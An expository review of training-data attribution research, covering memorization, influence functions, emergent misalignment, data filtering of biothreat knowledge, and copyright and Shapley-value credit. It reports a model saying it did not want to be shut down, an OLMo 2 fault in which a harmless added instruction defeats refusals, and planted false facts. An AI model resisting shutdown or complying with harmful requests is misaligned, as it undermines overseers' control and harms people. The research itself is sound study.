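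Most researchers cannot train several hundred models. *TRAP* (2026) points out that two models trained the same way on complementary halves of the data are enough for an unbiased estimate. One pair gives a noisy estimate for any single document, because randomness in both the split and the training affects the result.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for a stricter threshold for memorization. Suppose a model trained without a certain sentence reaches a loss of 1.5 on it, but the loss then rises to 2.0 as the model overfits to its other data. A model trained with the sentence reaches 1.2. The leave-out gap at the end is 0.8, but general learning alone could have brought the loss down to 1.5, so only the remaining 0.3 counts as what the paper calls contextual memorization.

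In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planned the leave-out comparison for larger models before training. They pretrained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on web text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted, which made up at most 0.08% of its tokens. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies serve as a comparison group within the same model, so one training run gives an average effect for each number of copies.

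The 8-billion-parameter model memorized texts less strongly when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, although the number of copies was the same. In 1-billion-parameter models, texts inserted only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized at the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than those spread over the whole run. The effect of leaving out a document therefore depends on the rest of the dataset and on when the document appears in training, so the same document can have a large effect in one run and none in another.

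### When deleting random data lowers the error

Deleting a training example at random can improve a model. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, study models that minimize $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$, where $R$ is a penalty on large parameters. They prove that a random deletion lowers the expected test loss if certain conditions hold, even when the test data comes from a different source than the training data. The loss and penalty must be smooth, and the minimized sum must curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The first-order gain from a deletion must also exceed a bound on the higher-order terms.

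The first-order gain is an average of influence functions. Let $L$ be the test loss and $H$ the Hessian of the total. The average first-order change in test loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L^\top H^{-1} \sum_i \nabla \ell_i = -\frac{\lambda}{n}\,\nabla L^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla R,$$

because at the minimum the gradients of the data exactly balance the gradient of the penalty. The right-hand side is also what we would get by raising $\lambda$ by a fraction $1/n$. To first order, then, deleting a random example has the same average effect as strengthening the penalty slightly, and it helps when the penalty was too weak for the test data.

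The conditions under which deletion is shown to help are strict. Budhraja and colleagues give explicit conditions for ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty), and example constants that satisfy part of them. With those constants, the signal in the training labels would have to be below about a thousandth of the noise. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so deletion may help more widely. The mismatch between training and test data in this case is that only the training labels are noisy. But independent noise in the test labels would raise every model's loss by the same amount, so I interpret the ridge result as ordinary overfitting under a weak penalty.

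Their experiments go beyond the theorem. In simulated control tasks, networks had to infer conditions such as gravity from recent movements. Each network trained in six rounds, with new data collected in each round. After every round, the researchers deleted a random part of the stored data, so less of the older data remained. With the best of three deletion rates, the average worst-case shortfall against a controller that knew the true conditions fell from 0.82 to 0.53 for a small network. It fell from 0.50 to 0.43 and from 0.48 to 0.43 for two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. It rose from 0.57 to 0.62 for a larger network without such a memory.

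### Tracing unwanted behavior to training data

People who study why a model gives a certain answer often want a list of the documents responsible. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC influence functions to find the most influential passages in a sample of the pretraining data, for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For smaller models, the top passages often shared only words with the output. For the largest model, they more often shared its theme. When that model answered that it did not want to be shut down, for example, the top passages included science fiction about AI. Influence was spread over many documents, which suggests that these outputs were not copied from a handful of sources. The researchers also found that a document with phrase A before phrase B helped a model continue from A to B but had almost no influence on continuing from B to A.

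Nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the top passages, so these are findings about influence scores. Recent studies of fine-tuning have usually included retraining.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an unplanned fault in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The fault appeared in a late training stage that uses 378,341 pairs of answers, one marked as better in each pair. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on the two answers in each pair with the change in activity that goes with the fault. They ranked the pairs by how well the two directions matched, deleted the top 30,000, and repeated the whole stage. They did the same with three other ways of choosing pairs:

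| Pairs deleted, chosen by | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| internal activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| a gradient method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| chance | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |

The figures are the shares of harmful answers on 120 test prompts, and the original model's share was 7.63%. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the randomness of training. The three random deletions differ by about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of that randomness. The drop to 2.86% is much larger, so retraining confirms that the chosen pairs contributed to the fault, though it doesn't clearly establish which of the three rankings is best.

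*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a later OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They repeated each retraining with 12 combinations of initial parameters and data order. Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Deleting a random 20% changed little. They also divided the data into ten equal groups by score and trained on one group at a time. Training on the top group produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on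 the bottom group produced one about 20 points lower. The scores were thus informative across their whole range. Scores computed on one family of models also worked on others, but less well.

Two smaller checks support the same conclusion. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that deleting the top-ranked examples made a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B less "evil" on a rating scale, and that training only on the top 10 to 20% could make it more "evil" than training on the full mixture. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in training data, such as a Canadian origin for an Italian cheese. Models retrained without the ten top-ranked examples for each subject repeated the false facts less often.

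Simple methods sometimes do about as well as influence scores. In a test by Paulo and colleagues where half the advice was good, using an ordinary classifier of harmful text changed the misalignment rate as much as using EK-FAC scores did. If the responsible examples look harmful to a reader, searching for harmful text may be enough. Influence scores added more when every example was bad advice and the task was to find which examples mattered most.

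### Leaving out a whole topic

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from a language model's training data would keep the model from learning it. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats, which they flagged using a list of technical terms. In some versions, a classifier then decided which flagged documents to remove. This is a full leave-out experiment because the filtered models were not trained on the removed documents at any stage.

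The researchers measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and set aside questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording. On the strictest remaining test, the filtered models scored close to chance, but they showed no loss on unrelated abilities. They also resisted learning this material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They withstood over ten times more of this training than models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

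A deletion like this is hard for the prediction methods in earlier sections because it removes related documents together and covers all of pretraining. A predictor would also have to estimate the score itself accurately enough to distinguish a model at 36% from one at 26%, which is practically guessing when there are four answer options.

The experiment measures the combined effect of everything the filter removed, including harmless biology documents that used the same terms, so it doesn't show which documents contained the dangerous knowledge. Identifying them by pretraining would take another run for each part of the removed text.

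### Copyright and the model that never saw the work

In Gunn's example of the artist, the prediction is about a model trained without the artist's pictures. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned the same comparison into a requirement. For each protected work $C$ they choose a safe model that had no access to $C$, for instance one trained on all the other data. A generative model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

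$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^k \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

If the safe model produces a passage with probability $2^{-100}$ and $k$ is 10, then $p$ produces it with probability at most $2^{-90}$. The idea comes from US copyright law, where a claim of copying generally needs evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar.

Checking the inequality with a leave-out prediction requires accuracy on a logarithmic scale. An estimate within 0.001 of the true probability is useless if both probabilities are below a billionth. If the measurement is the base-2 logarithm of the probability, an error of 1 in the prediction changes the estimate of $k$ by 1.

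Vyas and colleagues train safe models instead of predicting how they would behave. They split the data into two parts so that each protected work is in only one of them, and train a model on each part. They then give every output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the first model was trained on a protected text and gives it probability 0.6, with 0.3 and 0.1 for two other outputs, while the second model gives 0.001, 0.699 and 0.3. The smaller values are 0.001, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.401. After rescaling, the protected text has probability 0.0025. No output can be more than $1/0.401$, or about 2.5, times as likely as under the safe model, so $k$ is 1.3 for this prompt. $k$ is larger when the two models' probabilities differ more. If a copy of the text is also in the second part, the second model is no longer safe.

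Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that near access-freeness does not prevent infringement and that models which satisfy it can still enable verbatim copying. One way this can happen is that the formula bounds each answer separately. If a prompt asks for the 57th binary digit of a protected file, a safe model can only guess, and is right with probability 1/2, so a model that always answers correctly satisfies the bound with $k = 1$. A user can then get the whole file by asking for each digit in turn.

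*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) raises the opposite objection. Copyright protects the expression in a work and leaves its ideas and facts free for others to use. A model might learn a fact from one book and state it in its own words. Its output would then depend heavily on the book, and a strict limit on that dependence would forbid a use that the law is meant to encourage.

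The causal question and the legal one can therefore have different answers, in either direction. For example, a model may reproduce a protected passage that it would have produced even without the plaintiff's copy, because it trained on ten other copies. The leave-out effect of the plaintiff's copy is then zero, but the output may well infringe. Whether training itself needs permission is a separate question. Wei and colleagues (2025) described the question of fair use in the United States as unsettled and suggested that courts could consider how much a model memorizes.

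Wei and colleagues also designed a measurement closer to the legal distinction. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different wording, randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data, and tested which version the trained model assigned a higher probability. A higher probability for the inserted version reflects its wording, since both versions state the same facts.

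Different measurements can give different answers about whether a passage affected a model. An 8-billion-parameter model had significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times into its training data than on passages it had not seen, but a test of verbatim completion found a difference only at 16 or more copies. The choice of attribution method can also change the answer, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. This is much harder to do if the parties to a dispute fix the deletion set, the measurement and the method before anyone sees a result.

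### From "it would have changed" to "this is why"

If an output would have been different without $D$, then $D$ helps explain it. $D$ may also have contributed to an output that would have stayed the same without it, because other training data can supply the same information, as in the earlier example of two documents that state the same fact.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect a record's influence on a model. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Most records were unique, but 100 questions appeared five times, once with the true answer and four times with one token of it changed. Training on a record lowered the loss on that record by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates.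 Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average score of 0.36 on a measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for unique records. A privacy audit based on leaving out single records would therefore have wrongly rated the records with near-duplicates as safer than the unique ones.

Zhang and colleagues see the low scores of repeated text as an advantage because they wanted to separate memorized details from common knowledge. I think each view is right for its purpose. A researcher studying what a model learned from one document should leave out that document, but someone worried about a phone number that appears on five pages needs to leave out all five.

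If training examples are redundant, we can delete them as a group, provided we know which ones belong to it. Xiao and Aranguri deleted every pair whose preferred answer came from one of the four source models most common among their top-ranked pairs, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 7.63% to 2.33%. However, deleting a large enough group changes almost any output. Deleting all the pictures in a dataset would stop a model from imitating an artist, but that tells us little about the artist. We learn more from a group deletion if removing a random group of the same size has a much smaller effect, or if removing only part of the group wouldn't change the output.

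In the bad-advice experiments, the misalignment may not come from any small group of examples. Training on a random 5% of the examples made the model about as misaligned as training on all of them. So deleting the most influential 20% could not reduce the misalignment much, because the remaining 80% was far more than enough to cause it. The data as a whole caused the misalignment, and leaving out any part has little effect because so much similar data remains.

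Another reply is to average over many subsets. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, imagines adding the $n$ sources one at a time in a random order and gives each source the average change that it makes on arrival. If $v(S)$ is the measurement on a model trained only on the sources in $S$, source $i$ receives

$$\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

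The shares always add up to the measurement with all sources minus the measurement with none, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment. With two copies of a document, whichever comes first makes the whole difference, so each receives half. The same thing happens if the model needs both of two different documents to answer a question:

| | Either document is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
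| Effect of deleting the first | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting the second | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The single leave-out effects add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other, so they can't serve as shares of credit. But they do show whether the documents replace or complement each other, while the Shapley values are the same in both cases. The Shapley value divides credit fairly but doesn't explain how the output came about.

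Each person's share also depends on what counts as a source. If two people each contribute one copy of the document, each receives half. If one of them uploads nine copies and each copy counts as a source, that person receives nine tenths. Counting each contributor as a single source restores the equal split.

Averages over random halves of the data, sometimes presented as a shortcut to the Shapley value, weight subsets differently. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while random halves almost never include small subsets. With ten copies of a document, each copy has a Shapley value of 1/10 but an average effect of 1/512 in random halves. The relation is therefore looser than Feldman and Zhang suggest when they describe their estimate at one half as closely related to the Shapley value. The Shapley value's weight on small subsets is also a drawback, because a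 model trained on fifty pictures can barely draw anything, and it is hard to see why an artist's contribution to such a model should count in a dispute over one trained on millions.

None of these averages shows how the data had its effect. An example can teach a fact, a style or a format, or it can strengthen the fit to the data relative to a penalty, as in the theorem on random deletion, where the content of the deleted example doesn't matter. Paulo and colleagues found that models trained only on the 20% of examples with the lowest influence gave less harmful general advice, but these models also gave bad advice on the narrow subject less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Their general advice may therefore have been less harmful partly because they had learned the narrow task less thoroughly. The results of the deletion experiments hardly changed when the researchers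 repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps the same, so shorter training doesn't explain them.

Researchers can alter data instead of deleting it to tell mechanisms apart. Xiao and Aranguri kept the text of the top 30,000 pairs but swapped which answer was marked as better. Harmful answers fell to 1.66%, a lower rate than after deleting the same pairs, so the marking mattered, not just the subject of the text. But swapping worked less well than deleting with 3,000 or 12,000 pairs. Wei and colleagues replaced exact copies of invented biographies with paraphrases. The resulting models still output personal details in reply to new questions, so they had stored more than a fixed string of words.
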